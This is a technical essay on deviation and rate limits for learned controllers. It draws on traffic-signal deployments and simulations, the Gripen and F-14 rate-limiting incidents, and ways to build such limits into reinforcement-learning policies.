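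The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller that has run one busy junction in the town since August 2025. It simulates the approaching traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best timing from a set of allowed signal plans. Road users' time in traffic there fell by about 30%. The department does not say whether the controller's decision rule is learned. Restricting a controller to allowed plans can prevent unsafe or unfamiliar timings, but it keeps successive greens similar only if the plans are similar.

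The largest reported system is in Shanghai. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reports a trained model at 360 junctions and a 12.9% rise in average vehicle speeds, but neither figure measures how far the model may change a signal.

Learned controllers have also been used on motorways, where they set speed limits instead of traffic lights. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 controllers along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. In the six months from March 2024, the system made about 35 million decisions, and preliminary data show a 26% lower crash rate. Many learned controllers can therefore operate together on a busy public road for months, although speed limits cannot hold back a queue as red lights can.

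By 2021, an earlier trial in Greater Manchester had put VivaCity's learned signals at five junctions on a main road. According to Future Transport News' *Vivacity's Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals*, they could run for long periods without constant human monitoring, and automatic alerts told staff about faults or poor performance. Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* gives an early result of 30% shorter journeys on key routes. Greater Manchester has since bought Yunex Traffic's FUSION, as Kurrant's *Greater Manchester deploys adaptive traffic control to advance Bee Network goals* reports.

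None of these field studies compared the same learned controller with and without a deviation limit. More generally, *Sim2Signal* (2026) notes that researchers test each system built for a real site as a whole and at a single location, so it is hard to tell which of its features helped. A city could test the effect of the limit by alternating settings weekly, as Zou and colleagues did. It could run one learned controller with δ = 5 in some weeks and δ = 15 in others, and record the longest queues as well as the average wait.

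## What is lost when a controller can change only a little at a time?

A deviation limit worsens performance only when the best green time is more than δ from the plan, which happens when traffic changes by more than the planners expected.

### When demand jumps

Suppose a road closure diverts traffic through the junction in the running example, so that 30 cars arrive from the south in every 90-second cycle instead of 20. At one car for every two seconds of green, they need 60 seconds instead of the planned 40. The east–west road is quiet and can spare the extra 20 seconds, so the cycle stays the same length. The table gives the longest green that each limit allows, with the shortfall in seconds in brackets.

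| Cycle | Within 5 s of the plan | Within 5 s of the last green | Within 8 s of the last green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 (15) | 45 (15) | 48 (12) |
| 2 | 45 (15) | 50 (10) | 56 (4) |
| 3 | 45 (15) | 55 (5) | 60 (0) |
| 4 | 45 (15) | 60 (0) | 60 (0) |
| Cars left over after cycle 4 | 30 | 15 | 8 |

Under the deviation limit, 7.5 more cars miss the green each cycle while the road is closed, and after an hour 300 are waiting. The fixed plan would leave 400 waiting, so the learned controller makes up only a quarter of the shortfall. Under the rate limits, the queue stops growing at 15 or 8 cars, and a green slightly longer than 60 seconds can then clear it.

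In general, if the required green jumps by *G* seconds, a deviation limit loses *G* − δ seconds in every cycle until demand falls again. A rate limit loses a total of

*nG* − δ*n*(*n* + 1)/2

seconds, where *n* is the number of whole steps of δ that fit into *G*. Doubling the jump to 40 seconds raises the loss under the 5-second rate limit from 30 seconds to 140.

A rate limit also slows the controller's response when the surge ends. The north–south green has to pass through 55, 50 and 45 seconds on its way back to 40. If the east–west road is busy again by then, it gets 15, 10 and 5 seconds too little green in those cycles. A controller under the deviation limit can return to the plan at once. The total shortfall across both roads is the same under either 5-second limit for surges of up to four cycles, or six minutes, and is smaller under the rate limit only for longer surges.

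Engineers can avoid most of this loss if they predict the surge. If the evening plan sets 55 seconds of green, a controller with δ = 5 can extend it to 60 whenever needed. A deviation limit therefore hurts performance mainly in situations that nobody planned for, unless the design allows the limit to widen or move.

### Do larger steps help in ordinary traffic?

*VissimRL* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes three common designs for learned traffic signals, in which the controller picks the next phase, decides whether to keep or switch the current one, or sets the length of each phase before it begins. None of these limits how much the length of a green may change between cycles, so comparing them with capped designs gives a rough estimate of how much performance is lost to the limit, although the designs also differ in other ways.

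Wang and colleagues simulated 16 junctions in Shanghai, using traffic counts from one day of camera recordings. The table shows the average queue in metres at the nine four-way and seven three-way junctions.

| What the controller may do | Four-way | Three-way |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a fixed plan with 30-second phases | 17.7 | 2.98 |
| Recalculate the plan every ten minutes by a standard formula | 8.3 | 1.13 |
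| Choose any phase every few seconds | 3.7 | 0.48 |
| Keep or switch the phase every few seconds | 4.1 | 0.65 |
| Set the length of each phase freely | 5.0 | 0.78 |
| Change one phase per cycle, by up to 5 seconds | 5.9 | 0.83 |
| Change every phase once per cycle, by up to 6 seconds | 5.4 | 0.68 |

Wang and colleagues propose the last design. Compared with the most similar uncapped controller, which sets phase lengths freely, it produced queues that were 8% longer at four-way junctions and 13% shorter at three-way ones. In six further scenarios with invented traffic, its queues were 15 to 44% longer. The cap does not explain all of that gap, because the uncapped controller chose each phase length just before the phase began, while the capped one had to choose for a whole cycle, and the two learned by different methods.

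The cap also bought less steadiness than one might expect. Wang and colleagues scored each controller by how abruptly its adjustments varied from cycle to cycle, relative to the length of the phases. A phase that alternates between 20 and 26 seconds would score about 0.5. At four-way junctions, the free controller scored 0.66 and the capped one 0.58. The controller that could change only one phase per cycle scored 0.17, with queues 9% longer than the capped design's. Restricting how many phases may change did far more for steadiness than restricting the size of each change. (The score has a blind spot, though. A green that grows by 6 seconds in every cycle scores zero, because each change equals the one before, so the score misses the steady drift that a rate limit permits.)

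In a separate test, Wang and colleagues varied only the step sizes. Doubling the cap from 5 to 10 seconds made almost no difference in the traffic they tested. Allowing steps of 0, ±5 or ±10 seconds, rather than only 0 or ±5, shortened queues by 2% at three-way junctions and lengthened them by 3% at four-way ones. The larger set includes every step in the smaller one, so a perfectly trained controller could not do worse with it, and the slightly longer queues at four-way junctions must come from harder training or from chance.

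*A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* reports a similar result from a simulation of five junctions in Taoyuan. The researchers trained the controllers on morning peak traffic of about 4,800 vehicles an hour, then also tested them on late-evening traffic of about 1,800 vehicles an hour, which they had not been trained on. The table gives the average travel time in the evening test.

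| Changes allowed to each green (seconds) | Travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None (fixed plan) | 129 |
| 0, ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 | 158 |
| 0, ±5, ±10, ±15, ±20 | 145 |
| 0, ±1, ±2, ±4, ±8 | 124 |
| 0, ±1, ±3, ±9, ±27 | 126 |

Two of the learned controllers share a largest step of 8 seconds, yet one took 34 seconds longer than the other and did worse than the fixed plan. Because both have the same cap, this difference shows the value of fine steps but doesn't measure how much the cap hurts performance. According to the researchers, small steps let a policy keep the length of a green light steady in calm traffic, while coarse steps make it oscillate.

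In the more relevant comparison, raising the largest step from 8 to 27 seconds did not shorten travel time in the evening or at the peak. Peak travel time was 231 seconds with the smaller cap and 234 with the larger. Waiting time at the peak fell from 231 to 215 seconds, so the larger step may have helped some queues. Steps of 8 seconds were enough to beat the fixed plan easily at the peak, when travel under that plan took 384 seconds. The researchers did not train the same design without a cap. Unlike Wu and colleagues' signals, their controllers also received data on their neighbours' traffic while running.

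These results suggest that a cap of 5 to 10 seconds per cycle does little harm in ordinary traffic, probably because greens seldom need to change faster than that. Neither study simulated a sudden road closure. In both, small steps could add up to a large change over several cycles, so the results do not apply to a deviation limit, which prevents that accumulation.

### Deciding early and deciding rarely

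A controller also loses flexibility when it commits in advance. Treca, Garbiso and Barth (2020), in *Guidelines for Action Space Definition in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems*, simulated a single junction to measure this. One controller set the length of each green light before it began, while others decided every few seconds whether to extend the green light or switch.

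When traffic arrived evenly from all sides, the controller that set the green time in advance led to 30% more waiting than the best of the others. With most of the traffic on one road, waiting was up to 2.8 times as long. Slower learning may explain some of this, since that controller had to try about 40 possible lengths and the others had only two options. Wu and colleagues' controllers set their signals even earlier, at the start of the whole cycle, so they probably cause similar extra waiting before any deviation limit applies.

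Controllers that decided every second did well in even traffic, but when all the cars came from the north and south, they caused 22% more waiting than controllers using the best interval. Treca and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which starts with random choices. A controller that switches with a probability of one half every second has about a one-in-a-million chance of holding a green for 20 seconds, so it rarely learns that long greens are useful. Deciding every five seconds came within 5% of the best result in all six traffic patterns. In *Expression might be enough* (2021), shorter intervals helped a hand-written signal rule on all but one of the data sets from two Chinese cities.

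The interval between decisions also matters under a rate limit because it determines how quickly a cap of 5 seconds per decision lets the green time change. Wang and colleagues tested intervals of up to five minutes, with each change waiting for the end of a cycle. With 90-second cycles, a five-minute interval would therefore last four cycles. In the road-closure example, the green would then stay at 45, 50 and 55 seconds for four cycles each, and the loss would be 120 seconds instead of 30.

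In Wang and colleagues' simulations of four-way junctions, the average queue under the controller that could change one phase at a time grew from 5.9 metres to 13.5 when it could act only every five minutes. In one scenario, north–south traffic began to fall after 40 minutes, and this controller responded ten minutes later. Under the controller that could change every phase, queues grew only from 5.4 metres to 7.7. In five of the six invented scenarios, its queues became shorter when it acted less often, though in one of them only barely. The researchers suggest that control only has to keep pace with the traffic, and that acting more often than that can unsettle it.

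### How a rate limit can feed an oscillation

In all these cases, the limit removes part of the response. In a feedback loop, where each command depends on the effect of earlier ones, a rate limit can do more harm by delaying the response.

An aircraft's control surface is a hinged panel that turns the aircraft by deflecting the air. Suppose the pilot's commands swing smoothly between 20° up and 20° down, completing a full cycle every two seconds. To follow them exactly, the surface would have to move at up to 63° per second, but its motor can move it at only 20° per second.

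The surface therefore moves toward the command at full speed. When the command peaks and turns back, the surface is still below it and keeps rising. It reverses only when the falling command meets it at 10°. Once this pattern has settled, the surface swings half as far as the pilot asked and reverses a third of a second late.

The delay depends on how much the pilot asks for. Engineers express it as an angle φ, with 360° for a full swing, and when the surface moves at its maximum speed all the time,

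cos φ = (swing of the surface) / (swing of the command)

Here the delay φ is 60°, or a sixth of a swing. If the pilot doubles the command to 40° each way, the surface still swings only 10° and φ rises to about 76°. Commands of up to about 6° never require more than 20° per second, so the limit adds no delay to them.

A pilot can thus fly for hours without noticing the limit and then suddenly reach it. The aircraft responds late, so the pilot corrects harder, which makes it respond later still. When the delay is long enough, each correction adds to the next swing instead of opposing it. According to Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at Saab, the control system of a modern unstable fighter typically tolerates about 45° of extra lag, which is less than the 60° in this example.

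National Academies Press' *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* describes how a US team encountered this threshold while testing a backup control system on an F-14 fighter. The system moved the tail surfaces at no more than 10° per second instead of 35°. The team expected trouble, so it had the F-14 approach a tanker aircraft in stages and checked the handling at each distance. The handling was excellent to within about five feet of the refuelling basket. On contact, the F-14 began to pitch so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90°. Recordings from a later, similar event showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled in the last seconds, as the task changed from holding formation to hitting a small target.

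Cautious, stepwise testing gave no warning because every step before the last stayed below the threshold. The same could happen with a learned controller that engineers introduce in stages. Weeks of good performance in light traffic do not show what it will do when it first needs to change faster than its limit allows.

### The Gripen crash in Stockholm

The best-documented case is the loss of a JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, at a public display over central Stockholm on 8 August 1993. The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer must move the control surfaces constantly to keep it flying. The pilot's commands go through the same computer to the same surfaces. SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the report of Sweden's accident investigation board, reconstructs the crash from the flight recorders:

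1. The pilot finished a slow, steep left turn at a height of 270 metres and moved the stick to the right to level the wings. For a moment the stick reached its full travel.
2. The aircraft rolled faster than in rehearsal and went about 20° past level. The pilot reversed the stick and pushed it forward to lower the nose.
3. The control surfaces were now moving at their maximum speed. They fell further and further behind the stick, and the aircraft began to swing in both roll and pitch.
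4. The pilot pulled back hard to level the nose. Because of the delay, the computer's own correction pushed in the same direction at the same moment, and the nose shot up.
5. The computer needed ever larger corrections, faster than the surfaces could deliver them. About two and a half seconds after the aircraft had left the turn, nobody could control it.

The pilot ejected unhurt. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them fairly minor. According to an analysis quoted by National Academies Press, the delay between stick input and pitch response rose from less than 100 milliseconds to about 800 milliseconds once the limit took effect.

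SHK blamed an imbalance between the surfaces' limited speed and the stick and software, which let the pilot command more than the surfaces could deliver in time. Saab's engineers had known that extreme commands could make the aircraft stall, but had judged that no pilot would fly that way. SHK thought this judgement reasonable, but found that the known effects of rate limiting should have prompted a deeper analysis. In Saab's earlier landing simulations, pilots had struggled to keep control once the surfaces moved at maximum speed for more than about 2% of the time. The simulator also made the problem look rarer than it was, because pilots moved the stick less there than in real flight.

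The limit in this accident was mechanical, but Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson explain that the Gripen also had rate limiters in its software to keep the hydraulic motors from reaching their own limits. When a software limiter saturates, it too delays the response and raises the risk of oscillation. Saab kept rate limits, but FlightGlobal reported that its later software contained 11 filters that restrict the pilot's commands as the surfaces approach their maximum speed, so that the aircraft responds without delay when the pilot changes direction.

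When National Academies Press reviewed the evidence in the 1990s, it was unclear how often rate limiting starts an oscillation rather than worsening an existing one. Rate limiting appeared in most recorded severe cases, but investigators had often attributed the start of the oscillation to other delays.

### When slower systems are at risk

A rate limit can also delay the response of traffic signals, even though they change over minutes. Suppose the queue from the south is 60 cars longer than the queue from the east, and arrivals otherwise match the plan. Moving one second of green from the east–west road to the north–south road lets through half a car more from the south and half a car fewer from the east, so the difference shrinks by one car. A simple controller moves one second of green for every car of difference. The table shows the difference under three limits, assuming both roads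 always have cars waiting. A minus sign means the eastern queue is longer.

| Cycle | Up to 30 s from the plan | Up to 30 s from the plan, changing by at most 5 s per cycle | Up to 5 s from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 6 | 0 | −15 | 30 |
| 8 | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The queues are equal after two cycles without a rate limit, and nearly equal after four with one. But by then the rate-limited controller has made the north–south green 20 seconds longer than planned, and it needs four more cycles to return it to its planned length. During those cycles the eastern queue grows until it is 20 cars longer than the southern one, and the controller then has to correct this new imbalance.

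The 5-second deviation limit is just as slow overall but never overshoots. It limits the size of the correction without delaying it, so the controller can withdraw the whole correction in one cycle. Rate limits create the danger of lag, which hardly applies to a pure deviation limit.

On the ARPANET, uncapped routing overreacted and caused a swing, which a cap on each change reduced. Here the cap causes the swing, and the controller would have settled in two cycles without it.

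Whether such a swing matters depends on how quickly the controller can change compared with the system it controls. If a green light can change by only 5 seconds per cycle, it needs 12 cycles, or 18 minutes, to go from 10 seconds to 70, and a damaging queue can build up in much less time. If a heating valve takes ten minutes to open in a building that takes hours to cool, the delay hardly matters. It also matters whether the system is unstable without control. The Gripen was, so its swings grew, while the queues in the table are not, so their swing dies out after one overshoot. Late measurements or a stronger response to each car would prolong that swing.

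A better controller can avoid the overshoot. If it shifts the green by 5, 10, 15, 15, 10 and 5 seconds in successive cycles, it obeys the same rate limit and levels the queues in six cycles, half the time needed under the deviation limit. It must stop adding green while the southern queue is still 30 cars longer, and start reducing it when the difference is 15. A learned policy could discover this pattern if it is trained with the limit in place and observes the current green time as well as the queues. Adding a rate limit after training is riskier, because the policy was trained with commands that took effect at once.

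### Emergencies

Some situations call for the large, fast action that a limit forbids. A fire engine needs a green light immediately, and a crash can close a road within seconds. National Academies Press gives the threat of a mid-air collision as an example of an event that demands large control movements, which are also the ones most likely to run into a rate limit.

The usual reply is that a learned controller can make small adjustments in normal operation but should leave emergencies to a separate protection system with simple, fixed rules. On the two-lane road between two junctions in the earlier example, each second of green lets one car through. When the faulty northern junction was stuck at 10 seconds of green, the southern controller could cut its own green only to 35 seconds, so the road still gained 25 cars per cycle. A protection rule could cut the southern green to 10 seconds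 whenever the road was three-quarters full, which would stop the queue from growing.

This division of labour works only if the protection system has enough authority of its own. The Gripen had a protective function meant to keep the pilot from exceeding the aircraft's limits, but it was unfinished and acted through the same control surfaces, which were already moving as fast as they could. SHK concluded that an unstable aircraft must always keep some control authority in reserve for stabilisation. Similarly, a traffic signal's protection rule must bypass the limit on the learned controller.

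Detection also has to be fast. The Gripen had a warning that its control surfaces were moving at maximum speed, but engineers had delayed all warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms. The pilot saw the warning only when the aircraft was already beyond control.

Handing over control can itself cause an accident. According to National Academies Press, the crew of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994 had an autopilot that someone had mistakenly set to climb away. It trimmed the nose upwards while the crew tried to continue the landing. When they disconnected it and tried to climb, the aircraft was so far out of balance that it pitched up to 52.6° and stalled. Similarly, a protection rule for signals needs a clear order of priority so that the learned controller does not work against it.

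Returning control also requires care. If the protection rule leaves the green at 10 seconds and the controller can change it by only 5 seconds per cycle, the green needs six cycles to return to its planned 40 seconds. Resetting it to the plan at the handover avoids this delay but causes a 30-second jump, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

The reply is weakest for events that are too large for the limit but too small to count as an emergency, such as the road closure at the start of this section. Nothing has failed and no junction is blocked, but 7.5 more cars are left waiting in every cycle. A protection rule with a low threshold would step in early and keep the queue short, but each time it did, it would set a green outside the range of 35 to 45 seconds that neighbouring controllers could otherwise rely on.

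## How is a limit built into a learned controller, and how large should it be?

The learned controller must never be able to set a green outside the range of 35 to 45 seconds, although a protection rule may have to in an emergency. A step between the neural network and the lights therefore has to convert every output into a permitted green. Designers can build this step in several ways, which all keep the green in the same range but differ in how well the policy learns.

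### Correcting the output afterwards

The simplest method is clipping, which replaces a value outside the range with the nearest end of the range:

*a* = min(max(*â*, *b* − δ), *b* + δ)

Here *â* is the green time that the network proposes. A proposal of 50 seconds becomes 45, and a proposal of 42 stays at 42. An engineer can check this line of code without understanding the network.

Clipping treats each action separately, so it can violate a limit that links several actions. For example, a junction keeps its planned cycle length only if the corrections to its phases add up to zero. If a network outputs corrections of +8, −2 and −6 seconds for three phases, clipping with δ = 5 gives +5, −2 and −5, which makes the cycle 2 seconds too short. Projection instead finds the permitted combination closest to the network's output, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared differences. In this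 example, projection gives +5, −0.5 and −4.5, which keeps the cycle length. If each action has only its own cap, projection and clipping give the same result.

Another option is replacement, which discards a forbidden proposal and uses a known safe action, such as the planned green. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared replacement with other safety methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor drone. All the methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. With a deviation limit, though, replacing proposals with the plan creates a sudden jump. A proposal of 45 seconds gives a green of 45, but a proposal of 46 gives the planned 40. Such steep responses can keep neighbouring controllers oscillating.

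A baseline can also be used to test the quality of a learned controller's actions. *Reference RL* (Lu, Hegyi and colleagues, 2024) uses a conventional signal controller to calculate a reference action at every step. A separate value function scores this action and the learned policy's action. If the learned action scores lower, the program draws another from the policy, and after a set number of failed attempts it uses the reference action. This is meant to keep traffic moving acceptably while the policy trains on real roads. The method does not limit the distance between the two actions, so a 70-second green can pass if it scores at least as well as the reference action. Neighbouring controllers therefore cannot rely on the actions staying within a fixed range of the reference.

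### Why corrected actions are hard to learn from

Suppose the best green is 43 seconds and the limit allows at most 45, but the policy proposes 70. Clipping reduces proposals of 70, 69 and 60 seconds alike to 45. Slightly lowering the proposal therefore has no effect at the junction, so training provides no evidence that a shorter green would be better. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, because many different proposals lead to the same action.

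The effect depends on where the designer puts the projection. If it is the last layer of the policy, the critic (the network that estimates long-run reward) scores the corrected green of 45 seconds, and its scores can show that 43 would be better. But a small change in the proposal of 70 would leave the green at 45, so training cannot use this information to improve the proposal. If the projection is part of the environment, the critic scores the proposal of 70 itself. A perfect critic would give every proposal above 45 the same score, so training would again have nothing to guide it. A real critic's errors may make the scores differ enough for learning to continue.

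Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With a learning method called TD3, whose policy always gives the same action in the same situation, placing the projection in the environment worked clearly better on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. They also prove that learning is identical under both arrangements for methods with random policies and a critic that scores only the situation, not the action.

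The usual remedy is to add a penalty on the distance between the proposal and the corrected action, while the projection still enforces the limit at every step. If the corrected action is 45 seconds, a squared penalty is 625 for a proposal of 70 seconds and 225 for one of 60, so training pulls the proposal back towards the range. With suitable penalty terms of this kind, projection inside the policy did at least as well as projection in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

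Clipping also distorts exploration, the random variation through which a policy discovers better actions. Suppose the proposals during training have a mean of 40 seconds and a standard deviation of 5. About a third fall outside the permitted range, and clipping turns them into green times of exactly 35 or 45 seconds. As Krasowski and colleagues point out, the policy therefore tries the edges of the range far more often than any single value in between.

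### Removing forbidden choices

When a controller picks from a list of actions, the designer can remove the forbidden ones before it chooses, which is called masking. The program sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the others to add up to one. If green times are in whole seconds, a deviation limit of 5 seconds around a 40-second green leaves eleven choices, from 35 to 45. Under a rate limit, the allowed choices depend on the last green, so the program has to update them each time.

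*Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022) compared masking with later correction at a simulated junction in Lemgo, Germany. The controller chose among eight phases, and safety rules determined which could follow which and when. In one version, a safety layer overruled illegal choices, while in another, a mask removed them before the controller chose. A third version added rules for driver comfort, which prevented the signals from turning all red and then giving green to the same road again. That sequence may be efficient, but it is stressful for drivers. The table gives averages over the five training runs of each version.

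| | Safety layer | Mask | Mask with comfort rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue (metres) | 63 | 52 | 54 |
| Longest wait for vehicles (seconds) | 66 | 54 | 60 |
| Longest wait for pedestrians (seconds) | 14 | 18 | 14 |

Two of the five runs with the safety layer got stuck on a poor policy, while none of the masked runs did. Without those two runs, the safety layer's average queue was 55 metres, so masking's advantage here came mostly from more reliable training. The comfort rules lengthened queues by about 4%. They also made the five runs more alike, probably because the policy had fewer choices to explore.

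Those rules make signals more predictable without limiting the size of any deviation. A designer who wants both predictable phase sequences and predictable green times needs a mask on sequences and a deviation limit, because the mask would still allow a long green and the limit would still allow an odd sequence of phases.

### An output that cannot exceed the limit

For continuous actions, the designer can choose an output formula that produces only permitted values. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the network's output range to the permitted range. If the network's outputs run from 10 to 70 seconds and the permitted green times from 35 to 45, an output of 70 becomes 45 and an output of 55 becomes 42.5. Every output gives a different green time, so training always has a gradient to follow. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives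 the same reason for preferring such mappings to projection, and adds that they let a policy explore the permitted range evenly.

A rate limit needs a formula that moves with the last action. Liao and colleagues use

*a* = *a*_prev + *R* · *u*/√(1 + *u*²)

where *u* is the network's raw output, which can be any number. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the action changes by less than *R*. *R* is δ or, if smaller, the distance left to the ceiling (when *u* is positive) or to the floor (when *u* is negative). The table applies this to a green with δ = 5, a floor of 20 seconds and a ceiling of 60.

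| Previous green | *R* for an increase | *R* for a decrease | Next green if *u* = 1 | Next green if *u* = 3 | Next green if *u* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 43.5 | 44.7 | 36.5 |
| 57 | 3 | 5 | 59.1 | 59.8 | 53.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 5 | 60 | 60 | 56.5 |

Near the ceiling, *R* shrinks only for increases, so the green can still fall at full speed. A robot has a separate *R* for each joint, so a joint close to its bound does not slow the others.

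The formula's own weakness is that the action responds little to changes in *u* when *u* is large. The slope of the action with respect to *u* is *R*/(1 + *u*²)^(3/2), which never reaches zero while *R* is positive but is only about 3% of *R* at *u* = 3. The hyperbolic tangent, a common alternative, has a slope of only 1% of *R* there, and its slope shrinks much faster as *u* increases further. Liao and colleagues add a small penalty on *u*² during training to keep *u* in the useful range.

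### Why a rate-limited policy needs its previous action

In the table, the same output of *u* = 1 produces a green of 43.5, 59.1 or 60 seconds, depending on the previous green. A policy that receives only the queue lengths cannot distinguish these cases. If the next green should be 60 seconds, the right output depends on whether the last one was 40 or 57 seconds. The critic would likewise have to give one score to an output with three different results.

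Reinforcement learning normally assumes the Markov property, which means that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. A rate limit breaks this assumption, because the last action determines which actions are possible now. Liao and colleagues prove that adding the last action to the policy's observations restores it:

*s̃_t* = (*s_t*, *a_(t−1)*)

The limit holds without this extra input because the output formula already uses the previous action, but the input matters for learning. With a deviation limit around a fixed plan, the policy does not need the previous action, since the permitted range is always the same. If the plan changes with the time of day, the policy should receive the current planned green time instead.

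### How much the method matters for robots

Liao and colleagues compared several ways of enforcing a rate limit on simulated walking robots. They trained the controllers with soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards some randomness in the policy to encourage exploration. The table gives the average return (total reward in a test) over five training runs.

| Simulated robot | Limit built into the output | Clipping that the critic takes into account | Projection that the critic does not take into account |
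|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs, 8 joints) | 3,112 | 1,998 | 1,517 |
| Humanoid (17 joints) | 5,620 | 5,204 | 5,191 |
| HalfCheetah (6 joints) | 4,290 | 3,796 | 1,798 |
| Hopper (one leg, 3 joints) | 2,610 | 2,319 | 1,278 |

On the Ant, the built-in limit doubled the return compared with projection that the critic ignored, but the difference was only 8% on the Humanoid. With TD3, the three methods ranked in the same order on every robot. Using the hyperbolic tangent in the output formula gave a return of 2,719 on the Ant, and results with Liao and colleagues' own formula varied widely between runs, so building in the limit probably matters more than the exact curve.

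The policy trained with projection also made larger movements. On the Ant, its average change per step was 65% of the maximum, compared with 49% for the policy with the built-in limit. Liao and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to stay at the boundary. Larger movements are a particular drawback if the limit is meant to keep control gentle.

In more detailed simulations, a Unitree H1 humanoid on rough ground fell in 49% of tests with the built-in limit and 88% with projection that was not modelled in the critic. On flat ground, the smaller G1 fell in less than 1% of tests with either method, so the choice of method seems to matter most when the task is hard.

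Giving all joints the same limit worked badly. One method restricted each combined movement to a ball whose radius was the limit of the slowest joint. By Liao and colleagues' formula, such a ball covers about 0.04% of the movements that the Ant's separate limits permit. The H1 fell in every test with this method. Traffic signals may also need a separate δ for each phase, because a 5-second change affects a short green more than a long one.

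All of this evidence comes from simulations of a single robot, where one policy observes and moves all the joints and there are no other learned controllers. The results show how a limit can affect learning, but the simulations did not test disruption between separate controllers.

Designers of a deployed system can combine a built-in formula, which helps the policy learn, with a separate clip after it, which guards against software errors. Liao and colleagues include an optional backup clip on the combined movement, which activates in less than 0.1% of steps.

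### Correcting a baseline that moves

Wu and colleagues' signals add a bounded correction to a fixed plan. This is a simple case of residual reinforcement learning, in which a learned policy typically adds a correction to the action of a fixed controller (*REFINEPPO*, 2026). The controller follows a fixed rule, but that rule can calculate a new baseline action at every step from current measurements.

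Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, applied this to voltage in distribution networks. Their baseline controller uses a model of the network to calculate how much reactive power each inverter should supply, with the aim of keeping voltages in range and wasting little power. Utilities often have only rough models, so the researchers gave the controller deliberately wrong ones, in which the resistance and reactance of every line were 1.5 times their true value on two networks and 1.3 times on a third. A learned policy then corrected the controller's output:

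*a* = *a*_model + *a*_residual, with |*a*_residual| ≤ δ

A final clip kept the result within the inverter's physical range. In the main tests, δ was 1 megavar for an inverter that can supply or absorb up to 2 megavars of reactive power. Liu and colleagues initialised the network's last layer with weights close to zero, so the untrained system behaved almost exactly like the model-based controller. An ordinary learned controller performs poorly before training.

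They then added a second learned policy, which treated the output of the first as its baseline and corrected it by at most 0.4 megavars. The table shows how much each design reduced the gap between ordinary reinforcement learning and the ideal result, which was calculated with an exact model. A reduction of 100% would mean reaching the ideal.

| Reduction in error | 33 connection points | 69 connection points | 118 connection points |
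|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of up to 2 megavars | 28% | 15% | 55% |
| Correction of up to 1 megavar | 44% | 50% | 75% |
| Second correction of up to 0.4 megavars added | 81% | 80% | 78% |

Starting from a good baseline therefore helped even when the correction could be large, and narrowing the range helped further. Liu and colleagues say a narrow range helps because the policy has fewer actions to search and the critic has fewer to evaluate. In their tests, the critic's error grew as the range widened.

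The second correction is smaller, but it adds to the first, so the final output can differ from the model-based baseline by 1.4 megavars. Liu and colleagues chose these ranges for performance, not to make the inverters predictable. They also trained the policies only for immediate reward, since inverters respond quickly and one action does not restrict the next. In traffic, one green light affects later cycles through the queues, so the results may not transfer.

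Their policy also needs measurements from the whole network, which does not fit decentralised execution. In *Partially Observable Residual Reinforcement Learning for PV-Inverter-Based Voltage Control in Distribution Grids*, Bouchkati, Sabirov and colleagues (2025) say that requiring full information is often impractical, and they present a residual policy that uses only the inverters' own measurements. In simulation, their method learned quickly and regulated voltage reliably.

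The approach has since spread to data centres, where the power demand of AI computing fluctuates quickly. In *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026), a neural network makes bounded corrections to the commands that a rule-based controller sends to batteries and supercapacitors. The network's last layer starts with weights of zero, so the untrained system behaves the same as the rule-based one. In the study, the network receives the exact demand for the next few moments, which a real installation would have to forecast.

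Some residual methods have no hard limit. *Residual Correction Models for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) learns corrections to a simplified calculation of how a grid should run, and only penalises large corrections. A penalty may be enough for improving a calculation, but it gives other controllers no guarantee that the corrections will stay within a given range.

### Choosing δ

The harm that neighbours can absorb sets an upper bound on δ. On the road between two junctions, the earlier worst case shows how many cycles the road takes to fill. Turned round, the same formula gives the largest limit that leaves an operator at least *n* cycles to respond:

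δ ≤ *R* / (2*s**n*)

*R* is again the spare room on the road, and *s* is the number of cars that cross per second of green. With room for 40 cars, one car crossing per second and ten cycles (15 minutes) to respond, δ can be at most 2 seconds. If the spare room falls to 20 cars at rush hour, the maximum falls to 1 second, so a single δ for the whole day will be either too large at rush hour or smaller than necessary at night.

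The bound applies to the sum of the two junctions' limits, because the road fills when one green grows and the other shrinks. Instead of 2 seconds each, engineers could allow 3 seconds at the junction where flexibility is more useful and 1 at the other. The same applies to the ten controllers with a shared error, whose swing was 10δ wide. If the system can tolerate a swing of 20 units, the ten limits must add up to no more than 20.

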